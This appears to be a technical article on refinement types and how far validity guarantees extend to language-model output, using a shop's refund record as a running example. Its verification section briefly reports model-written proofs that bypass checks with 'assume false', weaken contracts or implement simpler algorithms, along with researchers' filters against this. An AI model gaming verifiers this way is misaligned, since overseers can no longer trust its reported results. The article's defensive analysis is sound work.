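# Refinement types as output guarantees for language models

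## Refinement types and how a language model produces a value

A refinement type is an ordinary data type, such as "integer", combined with a predicate, which is a condition that every value of the refinement type must satisfy. A compiler can use refinement types to prove, before a program runs, that every value a function returns satisfies the predicate. Many programs now get values from language models instead, which generate text piece by piece and may generate anything. How much of the compiler's guarantee can still hold for these values depends on what the proof relies on and how the model produces its output.

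### From types to refinement types

A type describes a set of values and the operations that a program may apply to them. If `paid` is an integer, a compiler can reject a program that uses it as a street address, from the program's text alone. Many mistakes still get through, and *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020), a tutorial on building a checker, lists some: an integer divisor may be zero, an integer index may lie past the end of the array, and a date made of three integers may name a day that the month does not have.

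A refinement narrows the set. Suppose an online shop lets software approve refunds of up to 5000 cents. The type of a permitted amount is

```
{v : int | 1 ≤ v ≤ 5000}
```

which reads "the integers v such that v is at least 1 and at most 5000". The value 4700 belongs to this type; 0 and 5001 do not. A predicate may also mention other values in the program, so a function's type can relate its inputs to each other or to its result. In Jhala and Vazou's array example, the index must be smaller than the length of the particular array that the caller passes in.

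Jhala and Vazou trace the idea of refinement types back at least to work on LISP data in 1976, and Ada had integer ranges as types by 1980. Tim Freeman and Frank Pfenning introduced the term "refinement types" only in 1991, to address a problem in the functional language ML, whose type checker could treat a case analysis as incomplete even when it covered every case that could arise at that point. As Clancy explains in *Refinement Types, Annotated Bibliography*, the 1991 system let programmers divide a data type into subsets so that the checker could take the context into account. Conditions on integers followed later in the decade. In 2008, *Liquid Types*, by Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala, reduced the work of writing conditions by hand with a method that infers refinements for OCaml programs from a supplied list of candidate conditions. Liquid Haskell brought refinement checking to Haskell,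 and Vazou, Seidel and Jhala report in *LiquidHaskell* that they used it on more than 10,000 lines of code from popular libraries.

### How a checker proves a return type

Take a function that caps a requested refund:

```
cap : x:{int | x ≥ 1} → {v : int | 1 ≤ v ≤ 5000}
cap x = if x ≤ 5000 then x else 5000
```

The first line is the contract: given an integer of at least 1, `cap` returns a permitted amount. The second line is the code. The checker takes the two branches separately. In the first branch it may assume that x ≥ 1, from the argument's type, that x ≤ 5000, from the test, and that the result v equals x. It then has to establish

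```
(x ≥ 1) ∧ (x ≤ 5000) ∧ (v = x)  ⇒  (1 ≤ v ≤ 5000)
```

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". This is a question of subtyping, that is, of whether every value of one type is also a value of another. For refinements of the same base type, subtyping comes down to implication between the predicates. Rothgang, Peyrot and colleagues (2026), in *Lava*, a recent account of Liquid Haskell's foundations, give about the smallest possible case: an integer greater than 5 may go wherever the program requires an integer greater than 0, because 5 < x implies 0 < x.

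An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers, strings or arrays. It tests whether p implies q by searching for a counterexample, in which p is true and q is false. Here it would need an x between 1 and 5000 and a v that equals x but is below 1 or above 5000. No such values exist, so the implication holds. The second branch returns 5000, which is in the range, so the function passes.

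Now remove the test, so that the code reads `cap x = x`. The implication shrinks to

```
(x ≥ 1) ∧ (v = x)  ⇒  (1 ≤ v ≤ 5000)
```

and x = v = 5001 makes the left side true and the right side false. The checker rejects the function. It does so even if every caller happens to pass small numbers, because the proof has to cover every argument that the contract allows. Vazou, Seidel and colleagues, in *Refinement Types For Haskell*, work the same contrast with division. Given a y of at least 0, their checker rejects a division by y and accepts a division by y + 1.

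All this depends on keeping the predicates simple. Jhala and Vazou restrict theirs to a logic in which a solver can always return yes or no, essentially linear arithmetic without "for all" or "there exists". Outside such a logic, the solver may return "unknown".

### What the proof covers

A soundness theorem connects the checker's result to what happens when the program runs. In *Mechanizing Refinement Types*, Borkowski, Vazou and Jhala (2022) prove one for a small core language and verify the proof by machine, in about 9,400 lines of code. The theorem combines two properties, progress and preservation. Progress means that a well-typed program is either already a value or can take another step, and preservation means that each step keeps the program's type. So if a program of type `{v : int | 1 ≤ v ≤ 5000}` finishes, it produces a value in that range. This guarantee is static, which means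 that it is proved from the program text before the program runs and therefore holds for every run.

The theorem does not, however, imply that the program terminates. In many systems, refinement types give only partial correctness, meaning that if the program returns a value, that value satisfies the predicate. For example, Vazou and colleagues define a function `diverge` that only calls itself, forever, and declare its return type as `{v:Int | false}`, a type with no values. A standard checker correctly accepts the declaration, since the function never returns anything that could violate it. Termination needs a separate proof, which Liquid Haskell attempts. In the evaluation by Vazou and colleagues, it succeeded for 96% of the recursive functions.

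The same paper shows that a checker can accept an unsafe program if it assumes a predicate about a value that is never computed. Haskell postpones a computation until something needs its result, so a program can call `diverge`, which never returns, and still go on to divide by zero. A conventional checker assumes that the result of `diverge` satisfies its predicate, "false", and from a false assumption it can prove anything, including that the division is safe. The solution is to assume a predicate only of values that certainly exist by the time the program relies on them.

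The theorem also depends on assumptions. Rothgang and colleagues point out that a user of Liquid Haskell has to trust the compiler, the solver and the checker. Jhala and Vazou treat addition as mathematical addition, which differs from addition on fixed-width machine integers when the result overflows.

### How a language model writes a value

A language model writes its output in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model takes the prompt and the prefix (the part of the output written so far) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats. A special end token marks the output as complete. If the sampler never draws it, the software stops generation at a length limit, perhaps in the middle of a number. The probability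 of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token.

Constrained decoding steps in between the probabilities and the draw. At each step a mask lists the allowed tokens. Every other token gets probability zero, and the sampler rescales the rest so that they sum to one, as *Constrained Decoding* (2026) sets out. If p(t | s) is the model's probability for token t after prefix s, and M(s) is the mask, the sampler draws from

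$$q(t \mid s) = \frac{p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in M(s)} p(u \mid s)} \quad \text{for } t \in M(s), \qquad q(t \mid s) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the model has written `"amount": 500` and assigns probability 0.6 to the digit 0, 0.3 to a comma that would end the number, and 0.1 to the digit 1. The digit 1 would make the amount 5001, so the mask excludes it. The probability of the digit 0 then rises to 0.6/0.9, about 0.67, and that of the comma to about 0.33. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

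Computing the mask requires looking ahead, because a token is acceptable only if the output can still become a valid value after it. According to *Play by the Type Rules* (2025), developers mostly encode their constraints as regular expressions or context-free grammars, two standard notations for describing which strings are well formed. Diffusion language models can fill in gaps in any order instead of writing from left to right. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) adapts the method to them by testing whether a partial output with holes still has a valid completion.

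### Why the proof does not carry over

The premises in the proof about `cap` came from the program text: the test `x ≤ 5000`, the constant 5000, and the declared type of x. A checker can also read the code that runs a language model and conclude that it returns a string. But everything that distinguishes a good refund from a bad one is in the weights, which contain no test or typed constant that could provide a premise such as v ≤ 5000.

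Under plain sampling, the statement "every output is a permitted amount" is false, not just unproven. The usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can produce any string within the length limit. Samplers that discard unlikely tokens shrink the set of possible outputs, but they choose which tokens to discard by the model's ranking rather than by the predicate.

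*$\lambda_A$* (Liu, 2026), a formal calculus for programs built around language models, gives a model call the type "string to string". To get a narrower type, the programmer wraps the call in a guard, which runs a decidable predicate on the result. Under Liu's type-safety theorem, the program either produces a value of its type or hits a guard failure. The calculus covers only the deterministic case, in which the same prompt always yields the same string, and its termination theorem assumes that every model call finishes. In a deployed system, a call can time out or run into the length limit, so its type is more accurately "text, or no answer" until the programmer adds a mask or a check.

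Masks and checks are ordinary code, so they can be proved correct like other code. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a computer-verified correctness theorem for the core of GreatGramma, an existing algorithm that computes masks from a grammar. Under its stated assumptions, the theorem holds whichever model supplies the probabilities. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) instead applies the refinement to the messages a model uses to call outside tools. The predicate requires that the capability in each message belong to a declared set. A model can still produce a message that violates the predicate, but the program that dispatches the calls cannot pass it on.

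### Hybrid type checking

*Hybrid Type Checking* (Flanagan, 2006) is the closest precedent for this mixture of proof and run-time check. It allows arbitrary predicates in types, and implication between such predicates is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. If the checker proves the implication, it accepts the code unchanged. If it refutes the implication, it rejects the program. If it runs out of time, it accepts the program provisionally and inserts a cast, a run-time test that lets a value through only if the predicate holds.

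His example is a function that copies an n by m matrix into a flat array, with a return type that requires an array of length n × m. Code that allocates n × m cells passes the type check immediately. Code that allocates m × n cells also passes if the theorem prover can show that the order of multiplication doesn't matter; otherwise the compiler adds a redundant cast that never fails. If the code allocates m × m cells by mistake, the compiler reports an error when the prover finds a counterexample. Otherwise it adds a cast that fails on the first call where the two sizes differ. Under the revised progress theorem, a finished run either ends in a value or contains a failed cast.

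In *Sage* (2006), Gronski, Knowles and colleagues built a programming language on this scheme. How much to prove and how much to leave to run time depends partly on how long compilation can take. *Executable Refinement Types* (2014) suggests that fast interactive compilers could do little analysis and production compilers a great deal. Not every cast labelled "hybrid" provides a guarantee, though. The "hybrid cast" in RANGER, the checker from *Practical Range Refinement Types with Inference* (2026), is an admittedly unsound way around the static rules.

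A language model fits Flanagan's scheme if the programmer explicitly casts its output to the refined type, which Flanagan's language permits. The output has type "string", and the string "hello" refutes the claim that every string is a valid refund, so a capable hybrid checker would reject a program that passes raw model output to the payment code. After the cast, the checker can reason statically. If later code computes `paid − amount` and needs a result of at least 0, the checker can derive that from amount ≤ paid without another run-time test. Flanagan proves that the casts inserted into a well-typed program never fail, so a failed cast points to a bug. When the value comes from a model, however, a failed cast is an ordinary event, and the program needs a way to handle it, such as asking the model again.

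### The refund record

A single example is enough to compare the methods. A customer writes to the shop, and a language model reads the message and the order record and writes a refund record with five fields, in this order:

| Field | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| paid | a whole number of cents | 6200 |
| amount | at least 1, at most paid, at most 5000 | 4700 |
| account | 8 digits, the last a Luhn check digit | 12345674 |
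| lines | whole numbers that sum to amount | 3200, 1500 |
| reason | text that the order record supports | "The lamp arrived broken." |

The predicate joins these conditions, called clauses, with "and". The Luhn digit is a common safeguard against mistyped numbers. Starting from the right, the check doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 12345674 the total is 30, so the number passes. Changing the final 4 to a 5 makes the total 31, so the number fails.

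The clauses get harder roughly in the order of the fields. The upper limit on the amount depends on a number the model has just written. The last digit of the account depends on arithmetic over the other seven. The lines have to add up to a total that the model wrote before the first line. The reason is hardest to check because no formula defines when an order record supports a sentence, so a checker has no exact condition to evaluate.

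### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Someone who says that a system guarantees its refund records may mean any of four things, and a system can easily satisfy some of them without the others. For example, a program could never call the model and always return a refund of one cent, with all the numerical fields in order. It would always return a record, and each record would satisfy every clause that has a formula, but the program would be useless.

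One guarantee is validity, which means that every value the program returns satisfies the predicate. A soundness theorem establishes this property, and a final check is enough to ensure it for any predicate that a program can evaluate. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constrained decoding, includes such a check. Validity alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects every value also has it.

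Delivery means that a value comes back. As with `diverge`, a type guarantee on a language model's output does not ensure delivery. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) aims for code that is provably well typed "upon termination", but a model that keeps extending an expression until it reaches the length limit has not terminated in that sense.

A third promise, fidelity, is that enforcement preserves the model's relative preferences among valid values. If the model assigns a refund of 4700 cents twice the probability of one of 1500, and both records are valid, the same ratio should hold after enforcement. The outputs should follow the conditional distribution, which is the model's own probabilities restricted to valid outputs and rescaled to sum to one. Masks can distort this distribution, as *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025)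 acknowledges, because they rescale at every step instead of once over whole outputs. ChopChop has a weaker theorem, which states that if the test behind the mask never excludes a prefix that could still succeed, each valid output is at least as likely with the constraint as without it. Some valid outputs can still gain far more than others.

The shop usually cares whether the refund is correct, meaning that it is the one the customer is owed. *DATUM* (2026) describes a system that checks language models' reasoning about space by applying fixed tests to what the models write, and it states openly that these tests cover form and not meaning. An entry can be well formed, accurately quoted and well typed and still contain an invented place name. The refund record has the same weakness. Suppose the customer paid 3000 cents and the model writes 6200 in the first field, paid. An amount of 4700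 then satisfies every numerical clause, and the shop refunds more than it received. An additional clause comparing paid with the payment system would catch this error, but not a wrong refund amount below the true payment.

Enforcement can also change how often the answer is right, though the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints sometimes reduce the share of programs that work correctly, whereas *Constrained Decoding* argues that masking a final answer generally improves it when the prompt, expected format and preceding reasoning stay the same.

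## Checking the finished value before a program uses it

A program can guarantee validity without touching the model's probabilities. It lets the model finish, turns the text into a record and tests the record before doing anything else with it:

```
get_refund(prompt):
    text = model(prompt)
    r = parse(text)
    if r is not a record:   return Failure(text)
    if P(r):                return r
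    return Failure(r)
```

P is the refund predicate without the clause about the reason, because no program can evaluate that clause exactly. The procedure's return type is "Refund or Failure", where Refund is the type `{r : record | P(r)}`.

### Why the final check is enough

Two of the procedure's three return statements return a Failure. The other returns r, and execution reaches it only after P(r) has evaluated to true, so r belongs to Refund. A type checker can prove this as it did for `cap`. The test supplies the premise P(r), which leaves P(r) ⇒ P(r) to prove.

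In this argument `text` stands for any string, so the result holds even if the model is badly trained, the sampler has a bug, or a customer writes a message to manipulate the model. Such a message can still get the customer a valid refund that the shop doesn't owe, but not a refund of 5001 cents.

A lemma in *ChopChop* shows that checking the complete string is enough to make a constrained decoder sound, provided the check itself is sound. The decoder returns a string only after the end token and a successful check, and it returns ⊥, for "no result", if it runs out of candidates. It never returns an invalid record, even when the monitor, the procedure that checks whether a prefix can still be completed, makes mistakes. An over-lenient monitor lets the model continue from prefixes that cannot be completed validly, and the final check rejects the results. An over-strict monitor loses valid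 records. For validity, a mask is therefore an optimisation, useful for the number of failures it prevents.

### What the argument takes on trust

The proof assumes that the parser, the code for P and the surrounding program all do their jobs.

The main danger with the parser is that two parts of the program read the same text differently. JSON, the usual text format for such records, does not forbid repeating the key `amount`, and parsers differ in which value they keep. Suppose the parser in front of the check keeps 4700, while the payment service parses the original text again and keeps 470000. The check passes and the shop pays out 470000 cents. The procedure therefore returns r, the record it tested, rather than the text. Many parsers also convert values silently. A lenient one may turn the string "4700" into the integer 4700 and drop any field it does not recognise. This is harmless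 as long as later code uses only the converted record.

The code for P can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. If it adds up the lines in 32-bit integers, which wrap around when a total gets too large, the three lines 2147483647, 2147483647 and 4702 sum to 4700 and match a refund of that amount. P should also give the same answer every time. If P looks up the customer's past refunds in a live database, another refund may go out between the check and the payment, making the record invalid by the time the shop acts on it. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky, 2026) requires predicates to be deterministic and free of side effects. Its prototype, which extends the compiler for the Scala programming language, does not enforce this for the functions that a predicate calls, and the paper describes a violation as a silent logical error.

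A program can also bypass the check. Scala's `.asInstanceOf` cast relabels a value as a refined type without testing it. A record that other code can modify poses a similar problem, because the amount may change after P has accepted it. Code review or a restricted dialect of the language can prevent these problems. Bovel and colleagues point to an experimental safe mode for Scala that rules out unchecked casts.

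The final check on a refund requires trusting a parser and perhaps twenty lines of arithmetic, but not the language model. That is much less to trust than the compiler, solver and checker that Liquid Haskell relies on. Rothgang and colleagues reduce Liquid Haskell's reliance on these by translating programs into the proof assistant Rocq, which checks the refinements a second time.

### What the rest of the program gains

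After the check, a static checker can rely on the refined type, as it can after one of Flanagan's casts. Suppose the shop's accounting code divides the amount by the number of refund lines. P guarantees that the lines sum to an amount of at least 1. An empty list sums to 0, so there must be at least one line, and the code can't divide by zero. A checker that has the definition of the sum can therefore accept the division without another test.

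The condition is that the program deals with the failure case. In the system by Bovel and colleagues, a refinement type can serve as a pattern, so that the program branches on the predicate:

```
parse(text) match
  case r: Refund => pay(r)
  case _         => sendToStaff(text)
```

In the first branch, r has the type Refund, and `pay` can require that type from all its callers. A programmer who expects the predicate to hold can write `.runtimeChecked` instead, which throws an exception if it does not. The pattern is usually better for output from a language model, because failures are routine. Compiled Scala code does not store the type of a list's elements, so a program cannot test a day's refunds with one pattern and has to filter the list record by record.

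### Validation libraries

In Python, the Pydantic library does much of this work. A programmer declares the fields and their limits, adds any clauses that involve several fields, and gets back either a typed object or a list of errors. The refund record could look like this:

```
class Refund(BaseModel):
    paid:    NonNegativeInt
    amount:  int = Field(ge=1, le=5000)
    account: str = Field(pattern="^[0-9]{8}$")
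    lines:   list[NonNegativeInt]
    reason:  str

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def clauses(self):
        if self.amount > self.paid:
            raise ValueError("amount is larger than paid")
        if sum(self.lines) != self.amount:
            raise ValueError("lines do not sum to amount")
        if not luhn(self.account):
            raise ValueError("check digit is wrong")
        return self
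```

Pydantic can export the limits on single fields as a JSON Schema, a standard description of a record's shape, which the program can put into the prompt or pass to a constrained decoder. The three clauses at the bottom have no counterpart in JSON Schema. Amit Verma (2026) points out in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that a pipeline with such clauses still needs validation afterwards, even if it constrains decoding. By default, Pydantic also uses a "lax" mode, which makes the silent conversions described above.

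Validation and parsing add negligible overhead compared with a single model call, according to *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2023). The paper introduced LMQL, an early language for declaring constraints on model output.

How often the check fails depends heavily on the model. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models produce random samples, discards malformed answers and queries the model again. On its real-world tasks, the small Llama-3.2-1B needed at least one retry for 68.6% of calls, while GPT-5.4 needed none.

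To study how outputs fail validation, Amit Verma sent questions through a pipeline of three model calls, each with its own Pydantic schema in the prompt, on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. After a failed check, the model got the error message and up to three more attempts. Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% passed. The most common failure, 681 of 1,126, occurred when a model wrapped the JSON in a Markdown code fence (the marks that set off code in formatted text) and the parser rejected it. When Verma removed the fence, 48% of those outputs passed and the rest broke another rule, mostly a length limit. A parser that strips fences therefore improves delivery considerably, and it cannot harm validity because P still runs on the parsed value.

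### What retries can and cannot fix

A program that gets a Failure can query the model again. Retrying does not change the soundness argument, because every attempt ends at the same guarded return statement. How often the program still ends up without a value is an open question.

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k tries all fail with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

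If each call independently passes the check with probability p = 0.9 and the program makes at most k = 3 calls, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. A single call would fail 10% of the time, so retrying cuts failures a hundredfold while averaging only about 1.11 calls per request.

Independence is the doubtful part. Suppose that nine prompts in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails. The success rate on first tries is 90% again, but no number of retries brings the failures below 10%. In between lie cases such as a fifth of the prompts succeeding half the time and the others always:

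| Prompts | Fail after 1 try | After 3 tries | After 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| all succeed with probability 0.9 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 20% succeed with probability 0.5, the rest always | 10% | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| 10% never succeed, the rest always | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If prompt i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each try, the share of prompts that still fail after k tries is the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Because this function is convex, that average is at least (1 − p̄)ᵏ, where p̄ is the average success rate. An estimate that uses only the first-try success rate and assumes independence is therefore a best case.

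The failures in Verma's pipeline show a good deal of clustering. If each attempt failed independently 24.3% of the time, about 10 of the 2,896 steps would remain unsolved after four attempts, but 25 did. The comparison is rough, since the retries included error messages and were not independent by design. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 24 of the 25 failures, and in each of those 24 the same field exceeded its length limit on every attempt.

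Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues, in *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, ran 57 small programming tasks ten times each on four models and checked every result with a verifier. Most tasks came out right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 79% of runs, but it failed 8 of the 57 tasks all ten times. If every run had an independent 21% chance of failing, the chance of ten failures in a row on a given task would be less than one in a million.

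Failures can cluster because the program always takes the most probable token. It will then normally get the same text again, so a fresh retry is only useful with random sampling. Failures can also cluster because a prompt has no valid answer. If the customer paid nothing, for example, no amount is both at least 1 and at most `paid`. In other cases the right answer fails the check. If the shop owes a customer 6200 cents, the right amount exceeds the limit of 5000. Any amount that passes is then wrong, so the program would do better to report the failure and pass the case to a person than to keep retrying. Recording which clause failed on each attempt helps to distinguish these cases from bad luck.

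### Fresh retries and repair prompts

A fresh retry sends the original prompt again. A repair prompt adds the failed output and an error message, such as "the lines sum to 4600, but the amount is 4700". Repair did not do better than a fresh retry in most of the controlled comparisons from 2026, even though it gives the model more information.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma (2026) gave small coding models up to eight further attempts at each of 378 Python tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters eventually solved 74.9% of the tasks when it retried from scratch, but 68.8% when the prompt included its failed program and the test results. It also solved 68.8% when the prompt included the failed program and only a notice that it was wrong, so the test results added nothing. With 7 billion parameters, the difference between fresh retries and repair was negligible. Repair probably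 did worse in the smaller model because of anchoring, since models that saw their own failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% of fresh retries.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the two ingredients of a repair prompt. They worked with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and allowed four tries per problem. These are the numbers of problems that the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-27B solved, out of 167:

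| Added to the prompt | Solved |
|---|---|
| nothing but an instruction to produce a correct proof | 45 |
| the failed proof | 18 |
| the failed proof and its error message | 40 |
| the error message alone | 41 |
| an error message from some other problem | 39 |

The second row and the last three rows also include a notice that an earlier attempt had failed. When the prompt contained the failed proof, adding the error message helped a lot, but only enough to offset the harm done by including the proof. Without the failed proof, a correct message did no measurably better than an irrelevant one. DeepSeek-Prover, a smaller model specialised in proofs, solved 12 of 137 problems by repair and 34 by trying again. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of language models on interactive search tasks, reports that silent retries after invalid queries also worked better than error messages, because models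 that saw their mistake often repeated it.

Not all results agree. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), models write scripts for the 3D program Blender. Retrying with the error trace raised the share of working scripts in all 22 combinations of model and task type. About 90% of the initial failures came from mismatches with the current version of Blender's programming interface, and the trace identified the line to change. Stronger models may also make better use of feedback. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 15 rounds of repair nearly tripled Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in one verification language, but the open model GPT-OSS-120B did no better with repair than with the same computing budget spent on fresh attempts.

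For the refund record, this suggests choosing between repair and a fresh retry for each clause. If the lines miss the total by 100 cents, the error is local, and the message above contains what the model needs to repair it. Repair is riskier for the account number. Suppose the customer's number is 12345674 and the model copies it as 12345684, which fails the Luhn check. A repair prompt that reports a wrong check digit may lead the model to change the last digit, giving 12345682. That number passes the check but is not the customer's account, so the repair hides the copying error that the clause was meant to catch. With a fresh retry, the model copies the number again from the customer's message. Fresh retries also preserve the relative probabilities of the valid records, which matters for fidelity.

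If a program uses repair prompts, each message should list every error. In Amit Verma's pipeline, 354 of 1,101 retry messages reported only that the text was not valid JSON, although the record inside the code fence also broke a rule. Clauses that involve several fields add further delay because Pydantic checks them only after the individual fields have passed. A model may therefore fail three times, first on the fence, then on the length limit and then on the total.

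### When the model writes a function

A run-time check works on values that a program can test directly. It cannot confirm a function's type, because that type covers every possible argument. If the model writes a function, a verifier has to prove that the function has the required type, and the guarantee is then static again.

Part of the refund record suits this approach. The shop needs to split an amount over the items in an order so that the lines add up exactly, and ordinary code can do that. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the contract could be:

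```
method Split(amount: int, prices: seq<int>)
    returns (lines: seq<int>)
  requires amount >= 1 && |prices| >= 1
  ensures  Sum(lines) == amount
```

The clause after `requires` restricts the arguments, and the one after `ensures` is the refinement on the result. The model writes the body and the hints the verifier needs, such as a condition that holds on every pass through a loop. Dafny then uses an SMT solver to look for a counterexample, as in the proof about `cap`. If the solver proves that none exists, the shop can run `Split` on every later order without calling a model or checking the total. Dafny must also prove that loops and recursive calls end, so `Split` returns a value if it has enough time and memory.

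Success rates depend mostly on the difficulty of the tasks. In *AxDafny* (2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 250 programming-contest problems with contracts in Dafny. It produced a verified program for 11.6% of them in a single attempt. A system that fed the verifier's errors back to the model, for up to 20 attempts, reached 56.4%, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny but 7.8% in Lean, where the model has to spell out much more of the proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 43 whole software projects instead of single functions, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent proved every specification in 27 projects.

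A verifier, like a final check, guarantees what it accepts but also rejects some correct output. In the experiment by Kodetzki and colleagues, 87 of the 643 failed runs contained correct programs with a recursive call that the verifier KeY could not handle.

Users must also trust the verifier and its solver, and they must trust the contract instead of the predicate code. The check can be bypassed in a new way, because verification languages let a programmer assume a fact without proof. Dafny can prove any contract from `assume false`. Breen and colleagues reject programs that contain `assume` or any of three similar constructs, and they compare the contract before and after to make sure the model hasn't weakened it. Ye and colleagues start with a fresh copy of the project, copy in only the parts the agent was allowed to edit, and reject proofs that rely on axioms the agent added.

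Such a filter doesn't help when the contract is too weak. A body of `Split` that puts the whole amount on a single line satisfies the contract above but is useless for the accounts. Zhao and colleagues ran into both problems. Dafny accepted 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions, but only 40.3% remained after a second language model removed those that bypassed the proof or implemented a simpler algorithm than the task required. Contracts also usually leave out speed. When Breen and colleagues ran their 75 verified solutions to the easy problems against the original contest tests, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time, 4 ran out of memory and none gave a wrong answer.

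The verified function `Split` also needs its arguments, the amount and the items, which the customer has described in free text. If a language model extracts them from that text, its output is again a value that the program has to check before `Split` can use it.

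## Enforcing ranges, patterns and schemas during generation

A final check can reject a refund of 5001 cents only after the model has written the whole record. A mask can block that amount while the model is writing the record, but the decoder then has to check unfinished records, and the predicate P applies only to finished ones.

### Completable prefixes

A prefix is worth continuing if at least one continuation leads to a valid output:

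```
completable(s, P) = there is a string c such that P(s + c) is true
```

Here s is the prefix, + joins two strings, and c may be empty. If amounts consist of plain decimal digits, a record that has reached `"amount": 50` is completable, but one that has reached `"amount": 5001` is not, because further digits only make the number larger. After the prefix s, the mask allows a token t if s + t is completable, and it allows the end token if P(s) is true.

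Testing P itself at each step would be simpler, but it would reject every possible first token, because no single token, such as an opening brace, is a valid refund record. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes this flaw in an early design of the GRID engine, which restricts a model to valid SQL queries.

Completability can be much harder to decide than P. Suppose a field must contain a 20-character code with a given cryptographic hash. Checking a finished code takes microseconds, but deciding whether its first ten characters can still lead to such a code means trying the other ten. Completability is easier to decide for context-free grammars. A string s is completable exactly when the set of strings that begin with s overlaps the set of valid outputs. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* builds a combined grammar for the overlap and tests whether it generates any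 string. For an output with gaps, the first set instead contains every way of filling them. The test skips at least 98% of the combined grammar's rules, and generation takes less than twice as long on average.

An over-strict monitor rejects some prefixes that could still be completed. If it required four digits in every amount, for example, the shop could never refund less than 1000 cents. An over-lenient monitor accepts some prefixes that no continuation can make valid. A monitor that checks one field at a time would accept `"paid": 0,` although this leaves no valid amount. Researchers call over-strict monitors incomplete, and some call over-lenient ones unsound. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes whole engines as over-constrained if they block valid outputs and under-constrained if they let invalid ones through.

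### What a mask guarantees

Masked decoding returns only valid strings if the mask allows the end token only when P is true of the text so far. To prove this, suppose the decoder returns a string x. Then the sampler drew the end token after x. Tokens outside the mask have probability zero, so the mask after x contained the end token. By assumption, P(x) is true.

The end token plays the same role here as the guarded return statement in a final check, and the proof doesn't rely on any property of the earlier steps. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove the theorem for context-free grammars with a mask that also keeps every prefix completable. Completability matters for delivering an output but isn't needed for its validity. Suppose s is completable and the monitor is exact. Either P(s) is true, and the mask allows the end token, or some non-empty c completes s,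 and the mask allows a token for the first character of c. The decoder therefore always has a token to draw, if the vocabulary has a token for every character.

Without an exact monitor, the decoder can get stuck. GRID takes the permitted column names from the database, and one real database had a column called `Official_ratings_(millions)`. GRID's general pattern for column names did not allow parentheses, so the model could start this name but not finish it. Arjmandi encountered an empty mask, which leaves no permitted next token, within 100 generations. GRID now checks every permitted name against the pattern before generation starts.

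The theorem also needs excluded tokens to have a probability of exactly zero. A decoder that merely makes them unlikely can still draw one.

An exact monitor can't stop the model from reaching the length limit in the middle of a record. GRID therefore tracks how many tokens the shortest valid ending would take, and it appends that ending when few tokens remain. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, all 1,000 outputs were valid queries, but GRID had to finish 706 of them this way. Such an ending can easily be wrong. If GRID added it after `"amount": 4`, the number would stay at 4, and the refund would be 4 cents instead of 4700.

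### An automaton for the amount

For the range from 1 to 5000, an exact monitor needs very little memory. A finite automaton reads a string one character at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. Eight states are enough:

| State | Example | Next digit → next state | Can the number end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (nothing yet) | 1–4 → R3, 5 → A, 6–9 → R2 | no |
| A | 5 | 0 → B, 1–9 → R1 | yes |
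| B | 50 | 0 → C, 1–9 → R0 | yes |
| C | 500 | 0 → R0 | yes |
| R3 | 4 | 0–9 → R2 | yes |
| R2 | 47 | 0–9 → R1 | yes |
| R1 | 470 | 0–9 → R0 | yes |
| R0 | 4700 or 501 | none | yes |

After 500, the only possible digit is another 0, which makes 5000. After 501, any further digit would exceed the limit, so the number has to end, and a comma follows in the record. The states R3 to R0 only count how many more digits fit.

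With the automaton, an engine does not need to search for a continuation. All eight states can reach an accepting state, so a prefix can be completed as long as the automaton had a transition for every character in it. If an automaton has states that cannot reach an accepting state, the engine deletes them in advance.

The automaton is stricter than JSON, which also allows 4700 to be written as `4700.0` or `4.7e3`. This doesn't limit the shop, because the automaton still accepts one spelling of every valid amount.

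### From characters to tokens

Tokens do not line up with the single characters that an automaton reads, or with the units of a grammar. The model may write 500 as one token, as `5` and `00`, or as `50` and `0`. To test a token, the engine runs all its characters through the automaton from the current state. Suppose the model has written 5, so the automaton is in state A:

| Token | States | Result |
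|---|---|---|
| `00` | A → B → C | allowed (500) |
| `000` | A → B → C → R0 | allowed (5000) |
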